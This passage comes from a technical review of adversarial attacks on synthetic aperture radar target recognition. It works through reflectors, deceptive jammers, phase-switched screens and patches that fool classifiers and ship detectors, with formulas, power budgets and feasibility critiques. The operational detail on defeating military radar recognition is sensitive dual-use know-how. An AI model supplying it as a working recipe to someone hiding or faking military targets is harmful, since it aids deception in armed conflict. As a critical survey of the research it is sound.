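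SMGAA's scatterers transferred at an average rate of only 25.7 percent. Averaging over many views may explain the difference, because an arrangement that has to work on 72 or more images can't rely on how one network responds to the details of a single image. Redrawing the speckle similarly keeps a pixel attack from relying on those details. But the two studies used different networks, image scales and test sets, and nobody has compared the two attacks under the same conditions.

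### What it is worth to know the radar's direction

The group also tested an attacker who can estimate the direction to within an uncertainty $\Delta$. He aims a single reflector in the estimated direction and searches only for its position, using one image. In the first version, the fooling rate was 99.2 percent when he knew the direction exactly and 47.3 percent at $\Delta = 90$ degrees.

The 99.2 percent rate is the one to compare with earlier attacks, which assumed a known direction. It comes from the easiest case, because the group tested each position on the same image it had used to find that position. A single bright point in the right place can therefore change the label of nearly any MSTAR image, but this test does not show whether the same position would work on a second pass of the radar.

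The definition of $\Delta$ also creates a problem at 90 degrees. In the paper, the true azimuth can differ from the estimate by up to $\Delta$ on either side, so the window would be 180 degrees wide, but the reflector returns a strong echo over only 90. Half the test views would then show no reflector, and a rate of 47.3 percent would require near-certain success in the rest. More likely, $\Delta$ is the full width of the window. The result would then describe one reflector tested over the 90 degrees where it returns a strong echo, after a search on one view. That closely resembles the four-reflector test with 90-degree spacing, which had a rate of 52.5 percent.

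With one reflector, knowing the exact direction roughly doubles the fooling rate. An attacker without that knowledge can compensate by adding reflectors, but they make the scene more conspicuous.

### Testing the assumptions

The attacker knows the radar's specifications. MSTAR's files record the frequency, bandwidth and distance. The group estimated the remaining values from similar radars, then adjusted them until the simulated images came into focus. One estimate looks wrong, because the 500 MHz sampling rate is lower than the 591 MHz bandwidth it has to cover. Small errors in speed or pulse length would matter little as long as the peak has the right width and position.

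An error in pixel spacing would matter more. The settings Peng and colleagues used imply a finer spacing. If that spacing is right, the reflectors' distances on the ground would be about 50 percent too large. The simulated fooling rate would stay the same, because the simulation uses one spacing throughout.

The MSTAR images have no absolute scale in this set-up, so Lemeire and colleagues had to choose how bright a 0.3 m reflector should look. The first version sets its peak equal to the average brightest pixel of the vehicles, taken at their brightest angles. They argue that an attacker could correct any error by changing the size of the plates. This is consistent with the physics, because amplitude grows with $a^2$. Doubling the brightness takes 0.42 m plates, and halving it takes 0.21 m plates. Neither change alters how the triple bounces vary with direction. The unknown scale therefore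 affects the size of the reflectors more than it affects whether the attack is possible.

**Image formation.** Lemeire and colleagues assume that the range-Doppler algorithm formed the MSTAR images, whereas SMGAA resamples the data as the polar format algorithm does. Both can't be right about the same images, but the difference hardly affects where a bright point appears. Polar formatting treats the arriving wavefront as flat. For a point 10 m to the side of the scene's centre, at a distance of 4,500 m, the true wavefront deviates from a flat one by $10^2/(2\times 4500)$, or about 1.1 cm. That is a small fraction of a pixel but about seven tenths of a full turn of phase, so the choice of algorithm would matter in a simulation that modelled interference between the reflectors and the vehicle.

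The first version gives each reflector two coordinates and no height, although it lets the attacker put reflectors on the vehicle as well as around it. A reflector on a deck 1.5 m high would appear 0.4 m closer to the radar in an image taken at 15 degrees and 1.5 m closer at 45 degrees. The direction of the shift would also change as the radar moved around the vehicle, so no single corrected position would cancel it.

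The vehicle can hide a reflector on the ground from the radar. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.4 m tall hides a reflector 0.3 m tall anywhere within about 8 m behind it. The objective adds the reflector's echo even when the vehicle hides it, and does not require reflectors to face away from the vehicle. An arrangement could therefore depend on the echo of a reflector that the vehicle hides from every direction in which the reflector works. An attacker could exclude such positions from the search, but the fooling rate would probably fall.

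The objective contains measured images of the vehicle from all around. To use it as written, an attacker would need such images from the same kind of radar, a requirement that is missing from the list of assumptions. The test with 90-degree spacing shows that a few views may be enough. The attacker could also simulate the images, but Peng and colleagues found that perturbations lose 41 to 52 percent of their success rate when they come from simulated images.

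The classifiers were trained on a random 70 percent of the dataset, so they had probably seen most of the images used to measure the fooling rates, which may make the rates too low. More importantly, the rates may be too high because the search places the reflectors for one vehicle on one patch of ground. The experiments never test the arrangement after moving the vehicle to another field or turning its turret, or on a second vehicle of the same type.

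## Can jammers and programmable surfaces create the perturbation?

A corner reflector returns the radar's pulse unchanged, so its bright point appears where the reflector stands. A jammer, a transmitter that interferes with radar, can send the pulse back with a different timing and phase, so the image shows an echo where there is no object. An electronically switched surface can do something similar without transmitting. In principle, both can put a bright point where no reflector would work, such as in a vehicle's shadow.

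### Hiding a scene or faking one

Noise jamming fills the radar's frequency band with random signals, which raise the image background until it hides the vehicles. Deceptive jamming records the radar's pulse, alters it and sends it back, and the processor focuses it into a false vehicle or a whole false scene. *A Review of Synthetic Aperture Radar Jamming Technique* (Li, Huang et al., 2020) traces noise jamming of SAR to a 1989 book and describes deception as a main research subject from about 2000. In 2000, the US Naval Postgraduate School proposed a device that stores the pulse in digital memory, then delays and modulates it to produce false ships.

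Deception needs far less power than noise, because a copy of the pulse has the right chirp and the radar compresses it like a real echo. For the 5-microsecond, 591 MHz pulse in the simulation by Lemeire and colleagues, compression raises a matched echo about 3,000 times above random noise of the same power. If a radar's beam at 4,500 m is as strong as a 1 MW transmitter radiating in all directions, a repeater that also radiates in all directions needs about 1.2 W to imitate the 310 m² echo of a 0.3 m corner reflector. Noise of the same brightness needs at least 3.6 kW, and more once the radar combines many pulses.

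An advantage of noise jamming is that the jammer only has to know the radar's frequency and bandwidth. But as Li and colleagues point out, a blotted-out area shows the operator where something is worth hiding. An attacker who wants a tank to pass for a truck needs deception jamming.

### How a delay and a phase become a position

If a repeater holds the pulse for a time $t_d$ before sending it back, the false echo appears $c\,t_d/2$ farther away than the repeater. A delay of 20 nanoseconds moves it by 3 m.

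Cross-range position depends on how the phase changes during the flight. Let the radar fly at speed $v$ past a repeater at distance $R_0$, with $t=0$ at the closest point. The distances to the repeater and to a false point a distance $x$ farther along the flight direction are

$$R_J(t) \approx R_0 + \frac{v^2t^2}{2R_0}, \qquad R_F(t) \approx R_0 + \frac{(vt-x)^2}{2R_0}.$$

An echo from distance $R$ has a phase of $-4\pi R/\lambda$, so the repeater has to add the difference,

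$$\psi(t) = -\frac{4\pi}{\lambda}\big(R_F - R_J\big) = \frac{4\pi v x}{\lambda R_0}\,t + \text{constant}.$$

A phase that grows at a constant rate is a frequency shift, here $f_x = 2vx/(\lambda R_0)$. Each extra full turn of phase over the MSTAR aperture of 0.051 radians moves the false point by 0.31 m, or one resolution cell.

The repeater doesn't need to imitate the curved part of the phase history, because its signal travels the changing distance to the aircraft. If the attacker misjudges $v/R_0$ by 10 percent, a false point meant to appear 3 m from the repeater lands 0.3 m off. A false scene hundreds of metres wide needs much more accurate information and a lot of computation, since the repeater has to add up one delayed and shifted copy of the signal for every point. An adversarial perturbation made of three bright points would need only three copies.

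### A surface that switches its phase

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Manipulation Method of SAR Target Feature Based on Phase-Switched Screen*, explain how a surface can shift an echo without a transmitter. A phase-switched screen has a thin outer layer that electronics can switch between reflecting and transparent, a quarter-wavelength spacer, and a metal back sheet. When the outer layer is transparent, the wave travels half a wavelength farther and returns with the opposite sign. The screen therefore multiplies the echo by $+1$ or $-1$.

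Suppose the screen switches back and forth $f_m$ times per second and spends equal time in each state. Its effect on the echo is a square wave, which is a sum of pure frequencies:

$$m(t) = \sum_n c_n\,e^{j2\pi n f_m t}, \qquad |c_n| = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{\pi |n|} & n \text{ odd}\\[4pt] 0 & n \text{ even.}\end{cases}$$

Each term is a copy of the echo, shifted in frequency by $nf_m$. Setting $nf_m = 2vx/(\lambda R_0)$ gives the copy's position:

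$$x_n = n\,\frac{\lambda R_0 f_m}{2v} = n\,N\,\frac{\lambda}{2\,\Delta\theta},$$

where $N$ is the number of switching cycles during the aperture. The table shows the result for ten cycles with the MSTAR geometry.

| Copy | Amplitude, relative to an unswitched screen | Share of the power, each | Distance from the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First pair | 0.64 | 41% | 3.1 m either side |
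| Third-order pair | 0.21 | 4.5% | 9.2 m either side |
| Fifth-order pair | 0.13 | 1.6% | 15.3 m either side |

Switching within each pulse moves the copies in range. The processor treats a frequency shift in a chirp as a delay, so a shift of $f$ moves the echo by $cf/2K$, where $K$ is the chirp rate. Each full switching cycle within the pulse moves the first copy by one resolution cell, about 0.25 m for MSTAR's bandwidth. Moving it 3 m takes about 12 cycles in a 5-microsecond pulse, so the screen has to switch every 0.2 microseconds. Wang and colleagues put the switching time of current components at tens of nanoseconds, which is fast enough.

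The screen can produce a bright point in the vehicle's shadow because the switching rate sets the point's position. It also removes the echo from its own position, since $c_0 = 0$. Covering vehicle panels in such screens would darken them without the sub-millimetre placement needed to cancel an echo with metal. But the copies come in pairs, one on each side of the screen, so an attacker who places one on the turret also creates another elsewhere. This regular pattern makes the copies easy for an opponent to recognise.

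Feng's group first used phase-switched screens to falsify range profiles in 2016 and SAR images in 2018. In 2019 Wang and colleagues used an active frequency-selective surface to modulate target features (Ruan and colleagues cite the study in their survey). This surface is a patterned conducting sheet whose reflection changes when electronic components in it switch. Some such surfaces switch between reflecting and absorbing, which multiplies the echo by 1 or 0. The formula then gives half of the original amplitude left in place and an amplitude of 0.32 for the first copies, instead of 0.64.

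By 2023 the group had replaced the regular square wave with a random sequence, which smears the echo into a rectangular block. They tested this on a measured image of an aircraft about 25 by 30 m, taken by a 9 GHz radar with a bandwidth of 300 MHz. The simulated screen switched every 25 nanoseconds within the pulse and every 50 milliseconds along the flight path, producing a block of 80 by 80 m. When the screen's radar cross-section equalled the aircraft's, the outline was still visible. At five times the aircraft's cross-section the block mostly covered it, and at ten times the aircraft was unrecognisable. Hiding a target this way takes a lot of energy because the energy spreads over 6,400 m², whereas a few bright points in chosen places need much less.

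### Writing a universal pattern as a phase sequence

The first attempt to fool a classifier with such a surface was *SAR-GPA* (2022), by Liu, Xia and Lei. They start from a universal perturbation, one pattern that works on most images, and look for the sequence of phases that reproduces it. In outline, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \big\|\,I(\varphi) - \delta_{\text{univ}}\,\big\|^2,$$

where $\varphi$ is the phase sequence, $I(\varphi)$ the image it produces and $\delta_{\text{univ}}$ the universal pattern. The search uses Adam, a gradient method common in training networks. The abstract of the study claims effective attacks on three well-known recognition networks but states no fooling rate.

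Xia, Liu and Li developed this into the SAR Perturbation Generation Algorithm (SAR-PeGA) in 2023. According to Lemeire and colleagues, it finds the phase sequence closest to a universal pattern, generates the echoes and focuses them with the range-Doppler algorithm. The modulating devices sit only on the target. The attacker uses the classifier only to compute the universal pattern. The search for the phase sequence then treats all pixels alike, so part of it may go toward matching areas of the pattern that hardly affect the label.

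There are enough phase settings to draw such a pattern. An MSTAR image has about 85 independent samples in each direction, so one phase setting per sample gives about 7,200 settings, more than the number of resolution cells in an 88×88 chip. The setting would have to change every 59 nanoseconds within the pulse.

One limitation is that a screen limited to multiplying the signal by $+1$ or $-1$ produces an image whose brightness is the same at opposite points around the screen, whatever the code. A universal pattern does not have this symmetry. *SAR-GPA* assumes phases that can vary freely, which requires a more elaborate surface or several screens in different places.

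The signs of the pattern are harder to reproduce. A universal perturbation darkens about as many pixels as it brightens, but an echo from a surface, like one from a reflector, darkens a pixel only if it arrives out of phase with the ground's echo. The attacker doesn't know the phase of the ground's echo, which changes with the flight path. An image $I(\varphi)$ that matches the pattern well when simulated alone could therefore have a quite different effect when a radar adds it to a real scene.

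Researchers disagree about how physical these attacks are. Peng and colleagues name phase-switched screens as a way to carry out digital perturbations like their own, whereas *SAR-AE-SFP* classes phase-modulation attacks as pseudo-physical, along with those based on scattering models. SAR-PeGA simulates more of the signal chain than SMGAA does, because it passes the perturbation through a radar processor as an echo, but it is still designed to reproduce the pattern of a pixel attack.

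### Switched screens around the target

The Metasurface Interference-Guided Adversarial Attack (MIGAA), by Xie, Peng and colleagues (2024), does not use the universal pattern. According to Lemeire and colleagues, it places phase-switched screens around the target, modulates them with rectangular waves, forms the image with the range-Doppler algorithm and maximises the classifier's loss. The experiments use MSTAR.

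Choosing the screens' settings by a search over the classifier's loss suits these devices better. With rectangular waves, the formulas above determine where the copies appear, and the attacker chooses only a few numbers for each screen, such as its position and switching rates. The search can also account for the symmetric copies, because it scores the whole image they produce. For example, a screen on the grass 3 m beside a tank could put one copy on the tank and the other 6 m from it, where a classifier that relies on the background might also react to it.

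### Attacking with a transmitter

Zhou, Zhou and Xue (2025), in *An Active Jammer-based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, use a jammer instead of a surface. Their simulated jammer cuts the intercepted pulse into segments and gives each segment its own phase, which spreads the false echo over a chosen area. A cosine weighting of the amplitude keeps the sidelobes low. The attack then proceeds as follows:

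1. Take the target's recorded echo, or calculate one from its finished image.
2. Generate a population of candidate jamming signals that differ in strength, extent, position and segment phases.
3. Add each signal to the target's echo and form the image.
4. Classify the images and stop if one gets a wrong label.
5. Otherwise produce new candidates by differential evolution, and repeat until a limit on queries.

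(The published algorithm stops when the predicted label equals the true one, presumably a misprint.)

The table gives fooling rates on MSTAR. PR-SSAttack is an earlier scatterer-based attack, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of pixel attacks.

| Network | Jammer | PR-SSAttack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR-CNN | 99.4% | 99.6% | 77.6% |
| VGG19 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| ResNet50 | 92.2% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
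| DenseNet121 | 90.6% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 88.2% | 97.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 71.3% | 67.1% | 99.2% |
| Average | 90.2% | 89.5% | 92.8% |

The study reports an average of 90.88 percent, but its six rates average 90.2. Either way, the jammer is about as effective as the scatterers. Zhou and colleagues also report that the attack transfers to other networks, with a best rate of 75.57 percent. In a test on images of five aircraft types in four combinations of transmitted and received polarisation, the jammer fooled MobileNetV2 on 99 to 100 percent of images, so the method is not limited to MSTAR.

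The comparison doesn't include a jammer with random settings and the same power. A jamming signal spread over the vehicle would probably cause some errors even without optimisation, and the rates don't show how many.

The search also needs the target's echo, and the classifier's answer to every candidate, before it can choose a signal. A real jammer has to transmit while the radar is still collecting the echoes that will make up the image. It would need a signal prepared beforehand that works over a range of viewing directions, as the reflector arrangements of Lemeire and colleagues do, but the published experiments optimise for one image at a time. Adding the signal to the echo accounts for interference between them only if the echo has the right phase, which an echo calculated from a magnitude image would not have.

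### What the attacker must know and build

The least obvious requirement for a switched surface is timing. Wang and colleagues assume that the switching code restarts at the beginning of every pulse. If a real screen switches at 2.4 MHz without synchronizing to the pulses, the phase of its copies drifts from pulse to pulse, and this drift appears as a Doppler shift in the radar data. An aircraft flying at 100 m/s covers the MSTAR aperture in 2.3 seconds, during which a drift of 0.4 Hz moves a copy by one cell. The switching frequency would therefore have to match a multiple of the radar's pulse rate to within two parts in ten million. A small receiver that restarts the code when each pulse arrives avoids this problem, and a timing error of 12 nanoseconds would then change the phase by only about 10 degrees. Slow switching that shifts copies only in cross-range needs no such receiver.

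A flat screen, like any flat plate, sends its copies back to the radar only when it faces the radar. Wang and colleagues suggest building the screen as a corner reflector, but that changes the phases. At boresight the wave strikes each plate 55 degrees from the perpendicular. With an air spacer a quarter of a wavelength (7.8 mm) thick, the two states of one plate then differ by 104 degrees instead of 180. Over three bounces the difference adds up to 312 degrees, nearly a full turn, so if all three plates switch together, about 91 percent of the echo's amplitude stays where it was. A 4.5 mm spacer would fix this at boresight, though not in every direction.

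Bandwidth is less of a problem against a single radar. Across MSTAR's band, the spacer's phase is off by at most 6 degrees, which leaves about 5 percent of the amplitude unshifted. But a screen designed for 9.6 GHz would work badly against a satellite at 5.4 GHz, where about 63 percent of the amplitude would remain unshifted.

| Device | What the attacker must know about the radar | Power, in the example above | What could give it away |
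|---|---|---|---|
| Noise jammer | frequency, bandwidth | at least 3.6 kW | a strong transmission and a blotted-out image |
| Repeater | the pulse itself, wavelength, speed, height and pulse rate | about 1.2 W | a transmission, regular false targets |
| Switched screen | speed and distance for cross-range, chirp rate and pulse arrival for range | control electronics only | symmetric copies |
| Corner reflector | frequency band and resolution | none | the metal itself |

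Wang and colleagues prefer programmable surfaces partly because, they warn, strong transmissions attract missiles that home in on them. A noise jammer runs this risk, but a repeater that imitates a small reflector sends back no more power than that reflector would. The radar operator is more likely to notice the pattern of false echoes. *Radar ECCM for Time-Modulated Metasurface-Induced Electromagnetic Camouflage via Phase-Domain Decoupling* describes a method that works out a surface's switching code from the received signal, suppresses the false targets and detects the real one.

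Radars can also change their waveform from pulse to pulse, which defeats a repeater that resends an earlier pulse because the copy no longer matches. Some repeaters instead sample the current pulse and return slices of it. *An ISRJ Extraction and Elimination Method Using Phase Code Waveform* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a phase-coded waveform that helps the processor find and remove this kind of jamming. These waveform changes would probably not affect a screen that switches slowly to shift copies in cross-range, since it reflects whatever pulse arrives.

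A screen or jammer requires more knowledge and equipment than a reflector, but the attacker can reprogram it. He could prepare a code for each viewing direction and select one when the radar's signal arrives, whereas a set of four fixed reflectors has to work from every direction.

### What has run on hardware

In *Time-Modulated Metasurface-Assisted Moving Target Jamming for Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Ding, Mu and colleagues designed, built and measured a surface whose reflection phase they could control in real time, for waves arriving head-on and at an angle. This supports the claim that a surface can apply the required phases. Jammers are an older technology, and Li and colleagues mention a high-power noise jammer against SAR that a Chinese institute had built by 1997. They add that militaries publish little about jamming because a technique may stop working once opponents know about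 it, so the open literature may understate what exists.

The process by which a device would make the classifier mislabel a target has so far only been simulated. Wang and colleagues applied their switching code in software to an image that a radar had already taken, and Zhou and colleagues simulated the jammer and its signals. Lemeire and colleagues consider metasurface technology still immature. They chose corner reflectors for their attack because these are cheap and need no transmitter.

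## Do the attacks work on detectors that search whole scenes?

A classifier labels a vehicle already centered in a small image, called a chip. A detector must also find the objects in a whole scene, so an attacker can try to make it miss a ship altogether. Most published attacks on SAR detectors involve ships, which stand out against dark water and for which far more public images exist.

### From one label to millions of boxes

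A neural detector predicts many candidate boxes, each with a position, a size, a confidence score and a score for every class. YOLOv3, a widely used detector, predicts three boxes per cell on three grids of different resolutions. For an input of 800×800 pixels, this gives 39,375 boxes. The detector drops boxes with confidence below a threshold.

Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so the detector merges them by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes any box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next best survivor. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union,

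$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

A satellite scene is too large for one pass through the network, so the detector processes it in tiles. An image 24,000 pixels wide and 16,000 high makes 600 tiles of 800×800 pixels, and YOLOv3 would predict about 24 million boxes for it. If one empty box in a million passed the detection threshold, the operator would get about 24 false alarms per scene.

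These numbers affect hiding and inventing objects in opposite ways. To hide a ship, the attacker has to push down every box that could report it, because non-maximum suppression only deletes a box when a more confident one survives. If the best box falls below the threshold, the next best replaces it. In outline, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i\in B} c_i(x+\delta)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$ and $B$ is the set of boxes that overlap the ship. To invent a ship, the attacker needs only one box somewhere on empty water to exceed the threshold. Changing a label resembles an attack on a classifier, but it is impossible against a detector that knows only one class, and many ship detectors know only "ship".

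### What average precision hides

Detector studies mostly report average precision (AP). A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a box that a human annotator drew is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. To compute AP, the experimenter ranks all detections by confidence, goes down the list and sums the precision each time recall rises:

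$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (r_k - r_{k-1})\,p_k.$$

The mean over classes is called mAP, or mAP50 when the overlap threshold is 0.5. With one class, AP and mAP are the same.

A fall in average precision (AP) doesn't show whether an attack hid anything. Suppose a scene has four ships and the detector's results, ranked by confidence, are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three correct detections, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or 69 percent. If an attacker adds ten false ships and the detector is more confident in them than in the real ones, AP falls to 12 percent, although the detector still finds the same three ships. If it is less confident in them, AP stays at 69 percent, although the operator may now have ten extra ships to check.

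Small errors in position also count as failures. If a ship's box measures 20 by 5 pixels and the detector shifts it by 2 pixels across the narrow side, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. The ship counts as missed and the shifted box as a false alarm, even though an operator would still see a box on the ship.

### The images

The SAR Ship Detection Dataset (SSDD), from 2017, has 1,160 images with about 2,500 ships, from several satellites and at resolutions between 1 and 15 m. *A SAR Ship Detection Method Based on Adversarial Training* credits it with starting the use of deep learning in this field. Several larger sets followed:

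| Dataset | Content | Image size |
|---|---|---|
| SSDD | 1,160 images | about 500 pixels a side |
| SAR-Ship-Dataset | about 44,000 chips from Gaofen-3 and Sentinel-1 | 256×256 |
| HRSID | 5,604 images at resolutions of 0.5 to 3 m | 800×800 |
| LS-SSDD-v1.0 | 15 Sentinel-1 scenes, cut into 9,000 tiles | 24,000×16,000 before cutting |

Only the last of these is close to a real search task, because its tiles include large stretches of empty sea. In the others, nearly every image contains a ship, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in real use.

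Public images for vehicle detection are scarcer. SIVED, a 2023 dataset, combines MSTAR with other airborne images of similar resolution, between 0.1 and 0.3 m.

Ship recognition, in which a network names the type of an already cropped ship, uses separate data. OpenSARShip contains chips from Sentinel-1, labelled by matching each ship with the identification signals that ships broadcast. The resolution is about 20 m, so a ship 100 m long and 15 m wide covers about four resolution cells, or about 15 pixels. The 2020 study of ship identification networks applied FGSM, a one-pixel attack and JSMA, which changes the few pixels with the most influence on the output. Changing one pixel alters about 7 percent of a Sentinel-1 ship of this size, compared with well under 1 percent of a tank in an MSTAR chip.

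### Perturbing the whole image

The early attacks on SAR detectors, like those on classifiers, used methods developed for photographs. The survey by Ruan and colleagues lists *Impact Investigation of Adversarial Samples on CNN-Based SAR Image Target Detectors* (2023), by Peng Zhou and colleagues, among its FGSM attacks and cites two standard detectors alongside it, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3 predicts all its boxes in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. An attacker can hide a ship from Faster R-CNN by preventing the first stage from proposing it or by getting the second stage to reject it.

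*SAR Image Ship Target Detection Adversarial Attack and Defence Generalization Research* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed numbers. The group attacked their own ship detector on SSDD with the noise adaptive attack (NAA). NAA first changes the image in the direction that raises the detector's loss, with a step size that adapts to recent gradients. It then draws several patterns of Gaussian noise, adds the one that raises the loss most, and repeats the whole procedure. The group chose Gaussian noise because it resembles the additive noise in a real SAR system. The table gives the results, in percent, for undisturbed images, random noise and five attacks.

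| Disturbance | Precision | Recall | Success rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 97.6 | 0 | 97.9 |
| Random noise | 93.1 | 93.4 | 6.2 | 93.6 |
| FGSM | 18.7 | 19.1 | 79.2 | 19.2 |
| AdvGAN | 16.5 | 17.1 | 80.2 | 17.3 |
| SI-NI | 15.5 | 15.7 | 82.7 | 16.1 |
| TIM | 14.3 | 14.7 | 84.8 | 14.9 |
| NAA | 11.3 | 11.8 | 82.5 | 11.9 |

The detector clearly fails under all five attacks, while random noise lowers its score by only 4.3 points. NAA's lead over the other attacks is harder to judge, because it produces the lowest mAP but TIM and SI-NI have higher success rates. The group describes all the changes as invisible to the naked eye but gives no numerical limit on them, so some attacks may have been allowed larger changes than others.

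Precision and recall are nearly equal in every row. Precision is the number of correct boxes divided by the number of boxes, and recall is the number of correct boxes divided by the number of ships, so

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{number of boxes}}{\text{number of ships}}.$$

For NAA this ratio is 1.05, so the attacked detector still reported about as many objects as there were ships, but nearly nine boxes in ten were in the wrong place. If the attack had only hidden the ships, few boxes would be left. In one of the group's examples, the box shifts sharply but still contains the ship. Displaced boxes therefore account for part of the fall from 97.9 to 11.9 percent, though the table doesn't show how much. Such boxes might still lead an operator to the ship.

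The detector was also sensitive to the amount of training data. When the group trained it on half of SSDD, it reached an mAP of only 79.0 percent on unseen, unattacked images. In that setup, NAA lowered the mAP on the test images to 6.4 percent, and FGSM lowered it to 12.4 percent.

*Conditional Random Field-Based Adversarial Attack Against SAR Target Detection* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a conditional random field, a statistical model that scores a whole set of labels together, so that the label of one element depends on its neighbours. This suits an attack on a detector, because the detector's confidence in a ship may depend on the surrounding water or quay as well as on the ship. Ruan and colleagues place this attack among those that optimise a perturbation over the whole image.

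Carrying out these attacks physically is even less plausible for whole scenes than for chips because the scenes are so large. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) points out that an attacker would have to change how the entire imaged region scatters. An 800×800 tile with 10 m pixels covers 64 square kilometres of sea.

### Weakening the ship's own echo

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, object that earlier attacks on SAR detectors introduce noticeable changes and mostly neglect what a physical attack would require. Their adversarial attenuation patch subtracts brightness from part of the image. In outline, the attacker solves

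$$\max_{P\ge 0}\ L\big(x - M\odot P\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|M\odot P\|_2^2 \le E,$$

where $L$ is the detector's loss, $M$ is a mask that marks the patch, $P$ is the pattern to subtract and $E$ is a limit on its total energy. An energy limit restricts the overall change but lets the attacker concentrate it where the detector is most sensitive, for instance on the brightest points of the hull.

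A subtraction is probably harder to notice than an addition. A bright pattern on a dark sea attracts attention, and it may exceed anything a real ship would return. A weakened ship still looks like a ship, and because its brightness normally varies a great deal with the radar's viewing direction, an analyst has no reference value to compare it with. The attacker also can't subtract more than is there, which keeps the altered pixels within the normal range of the image.

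Against older detectors, an added pattern can even work in the wrong direction. The standard method, constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, compares each pixel with the clutter around it. A bright patch meant to confuse a neural network would trigger a CFAR detector, while an attenuated ship moves closer to escaping it. But it may not move far enough. If the sea's intensity follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, a false alarm probability $p$ per pixel requires a threshold of

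$$T = -\mu\ln p,$$

or $13.8\,\mu$ for one false alarm in a million pixels. A ship pixel with 1,000 times the sea's mean intensity still has 250 times that mean after the attacker halves its magnitude. A patch could therefore hide the ship from the neural detector and leave it obvious to a much simpler one.

The study reports that the patch degrades detection effectively, is hard to see and transfers well to other models. The experimenters use the annotators' boxes to place each patch. This is only a minor objection if the attacker is protecting his own ship, since he knows where it is and a device on board moves with it. However, the boxes also ensure that the patch always has the right position and size to within a pixel or so, and a real device would have errors in both.

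The physical attack is only an idea so far. Zhang, Qin and Wang envision a jammer that acts on the radar signal. The subtraction would correspond to the jammer sending back an inverted copy of the echo. This is harder than adding a false point because, like the echo of an added reflector, the copy darkens a pixel only if it arrives with the right phase.

A jammer meant to halve a pixel's magnitude makes the pixel brighter if the phase of its signal is off by more than 76 degrees. For Sentinel-1, whose wavelength is 5.5 cm, that is an error of 6 mm in the distance between the jammer and the part of the ship whose echo it is meant to weaken. Every bright cell on the ship needs its own correction, which changes as the ship rolls. The simulation subtracts pixel magnitudes, which is correct only if all of these phases are exactly right.

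A phase-switched screen would fit the idea better, since it alters the ship's own reflection and works even if the reflection's phase is unknown. But on a dark sea, the copies of the ship that the screen creates on either side might look like two new ships.

### When the target is only a few pixels long

A patch can carry a pattern only if the radar resolves it. The table shows how many resolution cells an object covers, calculated by dividing the object's area by the area of a cell.

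| Object | 0.3 m resolution | 1 m | 3 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, 7×3 m | 233 | 21 | 2 | under 0.1 |
| Coastal ship, 60×12 m | 8,000 | 720 | 80 | 2 |
| Cargo ship, 200×30 m | 67,000 | 6,000 | 667 | 15 |

At 3 m resolution, an attacker can arrange hundreds of cells on a cargo ship but only two on a tank. With two cells, the attacker can choose little except their brightness, so the attack becomes ordinary camouflage, which reduces the vehicle's echo until it resembles the ground. Results on ships at a few metres' resolution are therefore weak evidence about tanks in the same images. They might carry over to tanks at 0.3 m, where a tank covers about as many cells as a medium-sized ship does at 3 m, but the background would be grass and trees instead of water.

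Patches for optical images have a related problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* that current patches often work inconsistently across object sizes. They optimised a single patch to work over a range of sizes, and it hid objects from three YOLO detectors on MAR20, a set of aerial and satellite photographs of military aircraft. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) name distance as one cause in *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks*, since a patch blurs from far away and a nearby camera may capture only part of it.

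A target's size in the image is easier for the attacker to predict with radar. SAR resolution doesn't have to get worse with distance, because the processor can use a longer stretch of the flight path. In a given imaging mode, a ship therefore covers about the same number of cells from near or far, and the attacker can design for that number in advance. This is harder when several satellites with different resolutions watch the same harbour, or when the operator changes modes. Cutting the scene into tiles may also split the patch, a version of the offset problem that *ULAN* describes for cropped chips.

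### Do plain decoys already work?

The attacks do work on a CFAR detector, because a small metal reflector is enough to cause a false detection. In a single-look satellite image at 5.4 GHz with cells of 20 by 20 m, a sea that returns 0.01 m² of radar cross-section per square metre returns 4 m² per cell on average. The threshold for one false alarm in a million is then 55 m². A trihedral with 0.3 m plates that faces the satellite exceeds it, returning about 100 m². On grass that scatters six times as strongly as the sea, the threshold is about 330 m², and the plates have to be about 0.41 m wide.

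A reflector can also hide a real target from this kind of detector. If the ring of clutter around the tested spot has 400 pixels and one of them holds a reflector 10,000 times as bright as the clutter, the estimated background and the threshold both rise by a factor of 26. The detector may then miss a faint vehicle in the middle. Some versions of CFAR ignore the brightest pixels in the ring for this reason.

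A neural detector may discard a lone bright dot because it has learnt what ships look like, but this protection depends on resolution. At 20 m resolution, a small ship is little more than a dot, so a plain decoy should pass for one without any optimisation. At 0.3 m, a dot looks nothing like a tank, so an attacker would need many suitably arranged reflectors to fake a tank.

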